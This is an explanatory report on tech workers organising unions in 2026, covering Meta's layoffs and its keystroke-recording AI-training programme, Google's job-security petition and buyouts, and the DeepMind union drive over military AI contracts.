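# Why tech workers are turning to unions over AI, and what unions can do about it

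## What was reported in July 2026, and how unions work in the tech industry

A trade union is an association of workers that deals with employers on its members' behalf. Unions have been common for a century or more among miners, railway staff and teachers, but rare among software engineers. In July 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that more tech workers were organising in unions, including UK staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, and at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The newspaper attributed this to fear of AI-linked layoffs, heavier workloads and a loss of control at work.

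### From a petition to a contract

A union's main work is collective bargaining, in which it negotiates with an employer over pay, hours and other terms for a group of workers. Unions also advise individual members, support them in disputes with managers and organise strikes. Press reports use "unionise" loosely for several steps towards a collective agreement, and these steps require quite different things of the employer.

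Workers can petition their employer without a union. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that collects data on employees' computer use to train AI models. Other petitions gather evidence for a legal claim. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to sign because the unions have to show the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the British public body that decides applications for compulsory recognition, that a majority of workers favour their request. Signing does not make someone a union member, and Unite promises that Google will not see signatories' details.

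Workers can join a union without their employer's agreement or knowledge. A tech professional in full-time work typically pays £8.70 a month to United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a British union branch for the industry, according to UTAW's *Join us* page. Members can use the legal helpline from their first day, but a representative can help with an individual case only if the problem began after their first eight weeks. The employer has no general duty to bargain with members, however many join. Many reports described a spring vote at DeepMind as a vote to unionise, which caused some confusion. The voters were existing union members, 98% of whom backed a request for recognition. Nolan (2026) noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the wider staff had not voted.

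British unions can now also make access agreements, which let them speak to a company's staff about joining. The union Prospect announced one with Google on 2 November 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* that Prospect may meet employees in person and online and hold sessions in Google's offices. Google presented the deal as compliance with new legislation and said it would preserve "direct dialogue" with staff. The agreement does not give Prospect bargaining rights. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Prospect hopes to recruit enough of Google's 7,000 or more UK employees to seek those rights later. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advised that the new right of access is separate from union recognition but may lead to it.

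Recognition is an employer's acceptance, voluntary or ordered by law, that a union bargains for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. It can be hard to agree on who belongs in that unit. At the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, the UK staff's case went to the CAC in October because the union and the staff's formal employer could not agree on managers' place in the unit, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). In the United States, a union is usually recognised when the employer agrees or when the union wins an election among the staff.

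A recognised union can still win little, because an employer must negotiate but need not concede. The union secures terms only when the employer signs a contract, which can take years. Google workers formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Its first collective contract came in December 2024 and was with Accenture, a contractor that supplied Google's help-page team, according to the union's *Google Help Workers Ratify Collective Contract With Accenture* (2024). It covered about 25 people, including writers and design analysts. They won protections on remote work and workplace surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). The contract was a real gain for them, but it gave Google's own engineers no protections they could rely on.

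### The organisations

UTAW belongs to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has over 170,000 members in the communications sector. UTAW is running the recruitment drive at Meta in Britain and also organises at DeepMind, where the CWU is acting with Unite, a large union with members across many industries. The CWU and Unite had worked together at Google before. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* gave as reasons the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and complaints about performance reviews, pay and disciplinary procedures. It did not list military use of AI, which became the main issue in the later DeepMind campaign. The unions also applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) over Google UK, and the committee published the result in *CAC Outcome* (2025). Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following May.

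Prospect comes from a different part of the labour movement. It told Parliament that it had over 150,000 members, in fields including scientific research, defence, energy and telecommunications (Prospect, 2024). Because Prospect has access agreements with Meta and Google, staff at both companies may hear from more than one union hoping to represent them.

In the United States, the main union for tech workers is the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which is separate from Britain's CWU. One of its local branches, the Alphabet Workers Union, is named after Google's parent company and organises contractors' staff as well as Google's own. After Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, the branch's elected board urged tech workers everywhere to organise, in a statement that the activist group Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement reposted as *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA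 Calls on Tech Workers* (2026).

University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE) represents staff at the University of California, a public employer. In May 2026 it applied to the state's labour board to add 2,100 IT employees to an existing bargaining unit, for a total of 8,400. Belasco (2026), one of the organisers, wrote in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* that the members' contract provides better pay, protection against unilateral layoffs and the ability to bargain over the deployment of AI. The title's claim depends on who is counted. Bansal puts the university's tech workers at around 2,100 members, the number of newcomers, which would still be more than the New York Times Tech Guild's 700 or so. These are IT staff at a university, so their success is weak evidence of how engineers at Meta or Google would vote.

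Some of the groups in the news are not unions and do not bargain with employers. The Tech Workers Coalition is a grassroots network that teaches tech workers how to organise. What We Will, a newer group, helps workers affected by AI, including people Oracle laid off.

### Why engineers rarely joined, and the earlier waves

Money is the usual explanation for why tech workers have been slow to unionize. Tech jobs tend to pay well and come with stock options, a practice that Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. An engineer who owns shares gains when the company does, and may see little reason to bargain against it. Workers could also leave a bad job for another more easily than they could organize. An older essay reposted by Portside, a left-wing US website, describes an industry that saw itself as a meritocracy and treated changing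 jobs as a kind of freedom.

Culture and company rules added to this. Some years ago, the local broadcaster KQED covered an organising forum in San Francisco where some tech workers said non-disclosure agreements discouraged staff from talking to the media and to workers at other companies. Marybeth Seitz-Brown, a union organiser, told KQED that, like tech workers, the New York Times journalists who first organised in the 1930s had often thought of themselves as professionals with little in common with the other people they worked beside.

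These accounts come largely from organisers, tech workers and journalists, and nobody in them tries to measure which reason counted most. If high pay kept engineers out of unions, it should still do so, because pay at the large companies remains high. But if engineers stayed out because they could easily find another job, a weak job market would make joining more attractive. What two workers told Bansal fits the second explanation better. A Meta employee in London said colleagues used to accept high pay and some chance of a layoff as a "fair deal", until monitoring and other grievances were added. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer for 14 years, said he and his colleagues no longer had other jobs to fall back on. Both workers already favour a union, though, so their comments are weak evidence.

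Tech workers organised before 2026, and the earliest cases involved factory workers rather than engineers. KQED's *Tech Workers Organizing Is Nothing New* describes a 1992 strike led by women and people of colour at Versatronex, a Silicon Valley chip plant. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher whom Bansal interviewed, divides recent organising by white-collar staff into two periods. From about 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested over outside issues such as immigration policy, government contracts and discrimination. From 2019 to 2022, they turned to their own conditions, with pay-transparency projects, open letters for dismissed colleagues and the first unions. Mazo says they changed focus because companies had ignored the earlier protesters or retaliated against them.

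The first period centred on Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. Later that year, employees staged a mass walkout over sexual harassment. The organisers deliberately included contract and temporary workers, who, according to the technology magazine Logic, made up more than half of Google's workforce and had lower pay and fewer benefits. The Maven campaign succeeded through a petition and resignations, without a union. Current and former employees told Nolan that this leverage has since worn away as companies across the industry cut costs and laid off workers.

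The first formal unions were small. In 2019 staff at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh, a contractor to Google, formed what Bansal calls the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union followed in 2021. It was open to people at Google and its contractors, but Google did not recognise it. The New York Times Tech Guild, for the newspaper's tech staff, grew to more than 700 members. None of these unions gained the right to bargain for engineers employed directly by a company like Google or Meta.

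Politics has remained a motive for organizing. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager interviewed for KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026), became active because Israel's military used Google's technology after 2023. But Mazo thinks the present wave is different in kind from the previous two, because layoffs since late 2022 and companies' promises to automate programming have made tech workers feel far less secure.

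### Main events of 2026

- **April:** More than 600 laid-off Oracle employees sign a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer healthcare cover.
- **April or early May:** CWU members at DeepMind vote by 98% to seek recognition; Stan dates the vote to April, CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) to May.
- **By 5 May:** The CWU and Unite ask Google to recognise them for DeepMind's UK staff.
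- **12 May:** Meta employees post flyers in at least five US offices against the collection of their computer-use data.
- **May:** Meta lays off about 8,000 people; a group of its UK staff starts a union drive with UTAW, as TUC's *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter of the British union federation, reports.
- **19 May:** Google declines voluntary recognition but offers talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, a step that Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) describes as delaying a possible legal process.
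- **21 May:** UPTE files to add 2,100 University of California IT staff to its bargaining unit.
- **24 June:** Wikimedia Foundation staff in Britain request recognition, according to UTAW's *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition* (2026).
- **July:** Alphabet Workers Union members rally for job protections, and the Guardian publishes its report on tech workers and unions.
- **July:** A group of Meta employees sues over the alleged use of AI to choose people for layoffs, as told in CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*.
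- **By early September:** The Wikimedia Foundation's US staff win their election and join the CWA, the CWA announces.
- **September:** Prospect signs an access agreement with Meta, covering about 5,000 UK staff.
- **30 October:** The legal right of unions to enter British workplaces takes effect.
- **2 November:** Prospect announces its access agreement with Google.
- **By late November:** Staff at the Internet Archive, a digital library, ask for voluntary recognition, according to CWA's *Internet Archive Workers Launch Union Campaign with Communications Workers of America*.
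- **26 November:** News breaks that staff at Rockstar Games, maker of Grand Theft Auto, have voted against a recognition deal, in Kerr (2026), in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*.
- **Still to come on 1 December:** A ballot of about 1,200 DeepMind staff in London, in which, Steinhorn writes, the union needs more votes for than against.

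## The case for unions as protection against layoffs, workload and monitoring

The argument for a union as protection starts from the "fair deal" that the London Meta employee described to Bansal. The worker thinks the company has since made its side of that deal much worse, and listed "invasive monitoring", the training of "questionable models" and "absolute disrespect" as reasons colleagues were now ready to organise. On this view, pay is still high but has to make up for more drawbacks than before.

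The complaint about workload is tied to the fear of layoffs, because someone who fears the next round of cuts is badly placed to refuse extra work or new tools alone. Dan Freedman, the Google engineer, told Bansal that the company presses staff to do more work, and to do it with AI tools that in his experience do not work. He said leaders now want code shipped at once, whereas engineers used to take pride in careful work. Quartz (2026), a business news site, reported in its account of the July rally that his colleague Nobel Barakat has seen people "work longer and longer days" in the hope of avoiding a sudden poor rating. The technology site Futurism reported that Meta now counts the use of AI tools in performance reviews.

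Oracle's treatment of its laid-off staff shows most clearly why these workers want to act as a group. Several hundred of them, in different countries, met in an online channel and drafted the April letter on severance. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. One organiser told Bansal that the workers sent those too, and that human resources staff answered through a ticketing portal without giving their names or any explanation. The workers also claim that Oracle used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's questions, so this is one side's account. A recognised union could at least have made the company negotiate with the group.

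The Association for Computing Machinery published a larger interview study of US tech workers in October 2025, but all 44 participants were also worker-organisers. These interviews are a good way to learn how organisers explain their own decisions. They cannot show how many colleagues share those reasons, or whether the people who stayed out were less worried about their jobs.

### The layoffs at Meta

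Meta had cut staff heavily before it linked layoffs to AI. It laid off more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023, according to Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026). Two smaller rounds early in 2026 removed about 2,000 more, the Scottish technology site DIGIT reported. In April the company announced its largest round of the year, and on 20 May it eliminated about 8,000 jobs, around a tenth of its workforce. The cuts were expected to be deeper in Ireland, where staff numbers would fall from around 1,800 to just under 1,500, or about one job in six, according to Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026).

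Meta also moved about 7,000 employees to AI teams, according to Quartz (2026). Some of them told Bansal that their new work included labelling data for Meta's AI model. One employee asked in an internal chat, "can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" The employee may have been joking, but the remark suggests why organisers at Meta talk about dignity as well as job losses.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told people to expect such changes. He thought 2026 would be the year AI began to change work dramatically, and that one person using it could deliver as much as a team. Studies of jobs and workload are mixed on how far this has happened. Staff could feel insecure even without clear evidence, because their own chief executive was telling them that fewer people could do the work.

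Workers also resented how the layoffs were carried out. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) objected that Meta had dismissed people by email. It compared them with the Google employees who arrived at work in January 2023 and found that their badges no longer opened the doors.

### The Model Capability Initiative

News of Meta's May layoffs and its Model Capability Initiative broke in the same week of April, and the workers interviewed for Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* were on edge about both. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the initiative put software on US employees' work computers that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The software captures this data only in a set list of work applications, according to The Next Web (2026). At first, employees could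 not opt out.

Meta wanted the recordings because its models were good at research and coding but poor at ordinary computer use. They struggled to choose from drop-down menus or use keyboard shortcuts, according to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company argued that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could learn this only from records of how people work. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg denied the data was for surveillance or tracking performance. Meta also said its privacy protections had passed several layers of risk review before the launch.

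The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* says that staff asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, including the kind it requires before anyone processes employee data, and that nobody showed them a completed one. The signatories objected to the company taking their data without consent. Some feared that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents or credit card details, and others feared that Meta would use the recordings to build systems that could replace them.

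Zuckerberg's denial addresses workers' fear of being watched by managers but does little to address their fear of being replaced. Even if no manager ever looks at the recordings, an agent that can operate workplace software could take over some tasks from the people who trained it. This does not prove Meta planned to replace anyone. By September, the company had still not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

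On 12 May, employees left flyers in meeting rooms and toilets and on vending machines, calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on the right to organise. The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800. That is a little over 2% of Meta's workforce, assuming 8,000 jobs were a tenth of it. The share is small, but signing meant openly opposing a programme that the chief executive had defended, at a time when the company was cutting jobs.

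In June, Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption from the programme, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. The company told staff in a memo that it had heard their concerns about personal data and battery life and their wish for more control. Opponents replied that they wanted the programme scrapped "entirely, immediately, forever".

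On 22 June Meta halted the whole programme for a different reason. An engineer had discovered that people across the company could read the data, including private conversations. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) also covered the exposure. Meta called this a suspension and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back. It was still suspended two months later.

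The protest probably led to the pauses and exemptions, since Meta presented them in its memo as a response to staff. Its role in the suspension is less clear, because the suspension followed a security failure, although it was the kind of failure the signatories had in mind when they asked for the privacy reviews. All of this happened without a recognised union. A supporter of unions would reply that Meta can still restart the programme on any terms it likes, whereas Accenture's help-page staff can hold their employer to the limits on monitoring in their contract.

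### The union drive at Meta in Britain

The British campaign began with the London worker, who saw a choice between quitting and doing something about the company. The worker changed their display name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep", talked to colleagues about their options and contacted every union they could. The group chose UTAW. It recruits through a website, Leanin.uk, whose name refers to the best-selling book by Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from Reuters. Eleanor Payne, an organiser at UTAW, said staff were facing job cuts and "draconian surveillance" because of management's "reckless and expensive bets" on AI.

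UTAW does not appear to have published how many people have joined the campaign. A few weeks into the drive, the London worker told Bansal there had been "a good number of sign ups" and spoke of wanting to go "from hundreds to thousands". This suggests that at least a few hundred people had shown interest by June, though a sign-up is not necessarily a paid membership. The worker also told colleagues that 500 sign-ups would be enough to win recognition. That is about a tenth of the roughly 5,000 UK staff whom Prospect can now approach under its own agreement with Meta, described in *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access* (Kelly, 2026). It is also far below the majority support that Unite says it must demonstrate at Google.

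One interview and a union's statement are too little evidence to show how much monitoring motivated the union drive. The London worker ranked it high among the grievances, but Meta launched the recording software on computers in the United States. British staff may have expected it to reach them next. The layoffs and forced transfers may also have done more to start the drive, with monitoring the most vivid example of how the company regarded its staff.

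### Google's job-security petition

The campaign at Google has run longer and is better documented. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, traces it to January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people, about 6% of its workforce. Kaylee Lubick, a senior engineer, told the San Francisco radio station KALW that she joined after those layoffs convinced her that executives saw staff as "lines on a spreadsheet".

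In August 2024 the union began holding forums to agree on demands, and the following January it launched its petition inside the company with about 400 signatures. More than 1,300 people had signed by the end of that month, and more than 2,000 by April 2025, when the union tried to deliver the petition to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. It received no substantive response. By July 2026 the petition had more than 4,500 signatures. The union has about 1,400 members, so most signers had not joined it.

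Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* makes four demands. The first is that Google give everyone it lays off severance at least equal to the January 2023 packages. The union says packages have been shrinking since then. Google would also have to offer voluntary exits, on terms no worse than that minimum, before imposing any layoffs. A third demand, added in September 2025, would let people take their severance as extended paid leave instead of a lump sum. This would prolong healthcare cover, and it matters most to employees on work visas, who often have only a few months to find a new job before they lose the right to stay.

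The last demand is an end to rating quotas in GRAD, Google's performance review system. The union says that managers may give each rating only to a set percentage of staff, so someone must receive a low rating however well the whole team has worked. A speaker at the July rally called for an end to GRAD itself, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). Google denied in January 2025 that its ratings follow a forced distribution, according to a CNBC report cited in Ascott's *1,300+ Google Workers Petition For Fair Layoffs At Perilous Juncture* (2025).

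None of the four demands would stop Google from laying people off or limit its use of AI. Three of them set the terms on which people leave. According to The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ*, the union's pitch is about who bears the costs of AI and how guaranteed severance would give people enough security to take creative risks at work. Freedman told Bansal that the union would make "more powerful demands" once it had an understanding with the company about jobs. Starting with modest demands makes sense for a union that Google does not recognise, because colleagues who like working with AI can sign too.

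Koul mainly argues that Google can afford all this. She said at the rally that managers blamed economic headwinds for successive layoffs while the company's market value rose from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion. Alphabet's workforce also grew, from 190,167 in September 2025 to 204,757 a year later, according to *Google voluntary buyout offers reach Canadian employees* (Wilson, 2026). These figures support her point about better severance, but they are weaker evidence that the layoffs were unnecessary, because a growing company may still close projects and hire people with other skills.

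On 16 July about 20 workers took the petition to executives' offices at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, while more than 100 rallied outside. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, and two senior vice presidents were out, so the workers slid copies under their doors. At Pichai's office, a staff member promised to pass the petition on. Union leaders told KQED that this conversation had been productive, but Lubick's account in KALW's *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (2026) focused on the locked doors and dark offices.

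Koul told ABC7 San Francisco that staff were working in "an environment driven by fear" (*4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). Google did not address any of the demands in its answer that day. A spokesperson told KALW that the company respected people's right to "voice their opinions freely and gather safely". The union asked for a response within two weeks, and Google does not appear to have given one publicly since.

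### Voluntary exit offers

Google has moved furthest on voluntary exits. In November 2026 it confirmed that it had offered severance to some staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland who chose to leave. The offers were not a response to the July rally, since Google began making them in June, weeks before the union delivered the petition. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Swiss staff heard about the scheme in mid-June and that the first of them left in August.

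The union has a better claim to have influenced the programme as a whole. Google made its first major offer on 30 January 2025, about three weeks after the petition appeared inside the company, and further rounds followed in the United States and Britain. The union quotes Pichai as saying that the programme came from listening to employees and "gives people agency". After another round in February 2026, the union's board said that "organizing works".

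Google also had its own reasons to offer buyouts, though. The offers have left out Google Cloud and DeepMind, and Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, has named AI and cloud as the areas where the company wants to keep hiring. Executives have described the scheme as a way out for people who no longer agree with Google's direction or pace. Other companies have also found buyouts useful. In April 2026 the union wrote that no other large tech company had offered such a programme, but Microsoft announced buyouts for 7% of its staff that month and offered them to 60,000 employees in October. The petition may well have affected when and how Google acted, but buyouts also suited the company's plans, and the union has reported no comparable progress on its other three demands.

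The programme still falls short of what the petition asks for. The union's figure of more than 70,000 offers counts the people who were eligible, not those who left, and Reuters could not establish how many accepted in the five new countries. In one Swiss team of about 50, at least four people signed up. The Swiss terms were a month's pay for each year of service, up to a year's salary, which is generous to long-serving staff but leaves someone with two years at the company only two months' pay. Google also decides which divisions receive an offer, and an offer does not rule out compulsory cuts. In 2025 the company made an offer to its Platforms and Devices division and then laid people off there anyway.

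## The case for unions as a say over what AI is used for

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office began to organise mainly because they objected to armed forces using their work. They have had less reason than most of their colleagues to fear for their jobs. Google left DeepMind out of its buyout offers, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years because its researchers are scarce and its managers worry about losing them. The staff argue that the people who build an AI system should have some say over its uses, and that petitions no longer get them one.

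### From the dropped pledge to the Pentagon agreement

After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It dropped the promise from its published AI principles in February 2025. A DeepMind employee arguing for a union in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* wrote that much of the interest in organising came from this change. The CWU also traces the union drive to it.

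Staff were also angry about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. According to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), neither company may shut the service down or deny it to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But in 2022 The Intercept, a US news site, obtained training materials showing that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Tech Monitor linked the union effort at DeepMind to Israeli defence work well before the Pentagon agreement, and noted that Google had fired some employees who protested against Nimbus.

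In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Breese writes that this includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* quotes a DeepMind employee who told WIRED that the wording was "vague enough to be effectively meaningless". The day before the news broke, more than 600 Google employees, some of them directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work.

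One researcher tried to change the terms from inside the company. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how the researcher drafted limits that Google could have offered the Pentagon, and says that experts in military and surveillance law praised them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed, and the researcher then resigned. According to the essay, the contract contains no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and its terms are weaker than those OpenAI obtained. The researcher also argued, in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, that the contract appears to break a pledge that Hassabis and Jeff Dean, another senior figure at Google, had personally made.

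Google defends the agreement as ordinary support for national security. It told Gizmodo (*DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*) that it was proud to be part of a broad group of AI and cloud companies doing such work, and that it helps government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

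OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection AI made agreements similar to Google's. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, a decision the company challenged in court. Google could reasonably expect similar consequences if it refused too. But one DeepMind worker told the Guardian that the dispute showed the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner".

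The weak point in Google's defence is that it has agreed to allow more uses than it lists. Choosing targets in a war is a lawful government purpose, just as fleet maintenance is. Google made its commitment on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a press statement, and if the researcher who resigned is right, the contract doesn't hold the Pentagon to it. Google does not appear to have published the contract, so outsiders have to rely on people who have seen it or heard about it.

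Some staff would object even to a contract with strict limits. A DeepMind employee interviewed for Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* said leaders had repeatedly assured staff that Israel used their work only for administration. The employee replied that even administrative help made what they consider a genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Better drafting would not settle that disagreement, because it is about whether to work for these armed forces at all.

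### The vote, the letter and Google's refusal

Accounts differ on when the union vote took place, which matters because many headlines presented it as a reaction to the Pentagon agreement. On 20 May the CWU said that its members at DeepMind had voted "earlier this month". But according to Gizmodo, employees who spoke to the Guardian at the start of May said the vote took place in April, while Google was reportedly still preparing to sign the agreement.

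The vote was much more likely held in April than in May. The unions wrote to management on Tuesday 5 May, after a weekend and a public holiday, so a May vote would have had little more than one working day. The CWU may have been thinking of the day it announced the result. Members therefore probably voted before Google signed, although they may well have known from the press that an agreement was coming.

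John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, asked Google in the letter of 5 May to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly for at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. He gave management ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks. If it did neither, the unions would begin the legal process for compulsory recognition.

Google replied on 19 May, the last of the ten days. It refused voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through Acas. The CWU said workers' representatives would enter recognition talks "in an historic first", while a DeepMind spokesperson called the meeting "a standard next step", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). No union had got this far at a leading AI laboratory, but Google had not agreed to recognise the unions.

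The spokesperson also described the request in narrow terms, saying Google had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Unite and the CWU had sought recognition on those three subjects in their earlier petition at Google UK, and none of them concerns weapons. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues that staff may negotiate only over such matters, and not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Whether DeepMind is right is a question of British employment law, and the value of recognition to these workers depends heavily on the answer.

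The offer of talks opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend, Reuters reported. Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-June. Neither side appears to have published an account of what happened at Acas. The CWU had said from the start that it expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot within months, so it probably never counted on Google changing its mind.

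By the end of November the campaign had reached that stage, and Steinhorn reports that a win would let the union negotiate for the whole London office. That fits the statutory procedure, since a poll organised by the unions alone could not bind Google. The Central Arbitration Committee does not appear to have published a decision on DeepMind. Its record on Google UK concerns the unions' earlier application and dates from almost six months before Chadfield's letter. By early December, neither the unions nor Google had announced a date or a result for the DeepMind ballot.

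Two employees who support the union told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote. They spoke anonymously, and the campaign has avoided putting forward a leader, partly to imitate the student movement in Serbia. They also said management had first tried to discourage staff by claiming unions were undemocratic. A ballot of the whole office would be a good reply to that claim, because it would include people who never joined the union.

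### What the staff are asking for

The most far-reaching demand is for an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes it from a CWU statement. The staff also want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, but this would achieve much less. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, when the pledge was three years old and still in force. Since Google treated the two as compatible then, it could restore the pledge word for word and keep the contract.

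The old pledge would apply more directly to the Pentagon agreement, at least if the Pentagon wanted Google's help in building a weapon. Even then, Google could argue that it supplies a general-purpose model and that the customer decides how to use it. To rule out that argument, staff would need a pledge that covers use as well as development. They would also need one that Google could not withdraw on its own, as it did with the old pledge in 2025, and this is the main reason for seeking it through a union.

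The staff also want an independent body to oversee ethics. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan wanted employees to have a broader role, with "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in decisions about releasing products or even on Alphabet's board. The unions do not appear to have said whether the independent body or the employees with a seat could block a contract. A body that could only give advice might be ignored, like the researcher whose proposal the policy staff set aside.

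In August, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, which gave the organisers another argument for independent oversight. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Google may have had good organisational reasons for the move, but the move still shows that management can relocate an internal safety team whenever it chooses, which it could not do to an independent body.

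The organisers told Steinhorn that they also want a collective agreement to give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance. This right would protect an engineer asked to adapt a model for a military customer, but it would do much less for the larger number of people who improve Gemini itself. The Pentagon has access to the same family of models that Google offers to everyone else, so these researchers have no separate military project to turn down. To avoid contributing, they would have to refuse most of their job.

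This may be why the campaign pairs the right to refuse with demands that apply to the whole company. It also helps explain why DeepMind staff in several countries have discussed "research strikes", in which they would hold back work that improves the main products.

Demands about jobs rank lower. In ZNetwork, the DeepMind employee listed "assurances over automation-led redundancies" after the uses of the technology and the military contracts. Tech Newsday reported only that the organisers may seek safeguards on such layoffs and more openness about how customers use Google's products. The CWU did not mention jobs in its statement of 20 May. Still, jobs matter to some supporters. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that now was the time to unionise, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. They worry about losing their bargaining power later, whereas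 many people at Meta had already lost their jobs when the union drive there began.

All this evidence about motives comes from union officials and staff who were willing to talk to reporters. People who feel strongly about Gaza or the Pentagon are more likely to talk than people who joined for help with a pay dispute. The ranking of the demands probably reflects the organisers' priorities, since different people have given the same ranking at different times. It is much less certain whether the other thousand or so employees share those priorities.

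There is also a practical doubt that a company's withdrawal would stop the military work. Google gave up Project Maven after the protests, but the Pentagon carried on with it, and according to Computer Weekly it has reportedly been used to select targets in the war with Iran. If DeepMind's staff won everything they asked for, the Pentagon would still have agreements with six other companies. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said employees' leverage had never been "very direct" and worked by making controversial projects too difficult to continue. On that view, a union at one laboratory would make such work harder but could not end it, and would do more if staff elsewhere followed.

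Tech workers in the United States may unionise for other reasons. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people there worry more about AI threatening humanity's survival than about contracts with defence departments, and thought this fear could be enough to start unions.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

Supporters of the union also argue that people inside the laboratories see new capabilities before regulators or the public do, and need protection if they are to warn anyone. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who took part in the union drive before she left DeepMind, told Steinhorn that no regulation of AI could succeed unless workers had the power to speak. An anonymous colleague told the Washington Post that the public "deserves to know" about possible harms, and that staff speaking out was often the only way people learned of them (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google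 Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

Liguori found it hard to raise such concerns internally. She joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, work she now calls "building the nice face of the devil". When she came back from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Gaza and asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

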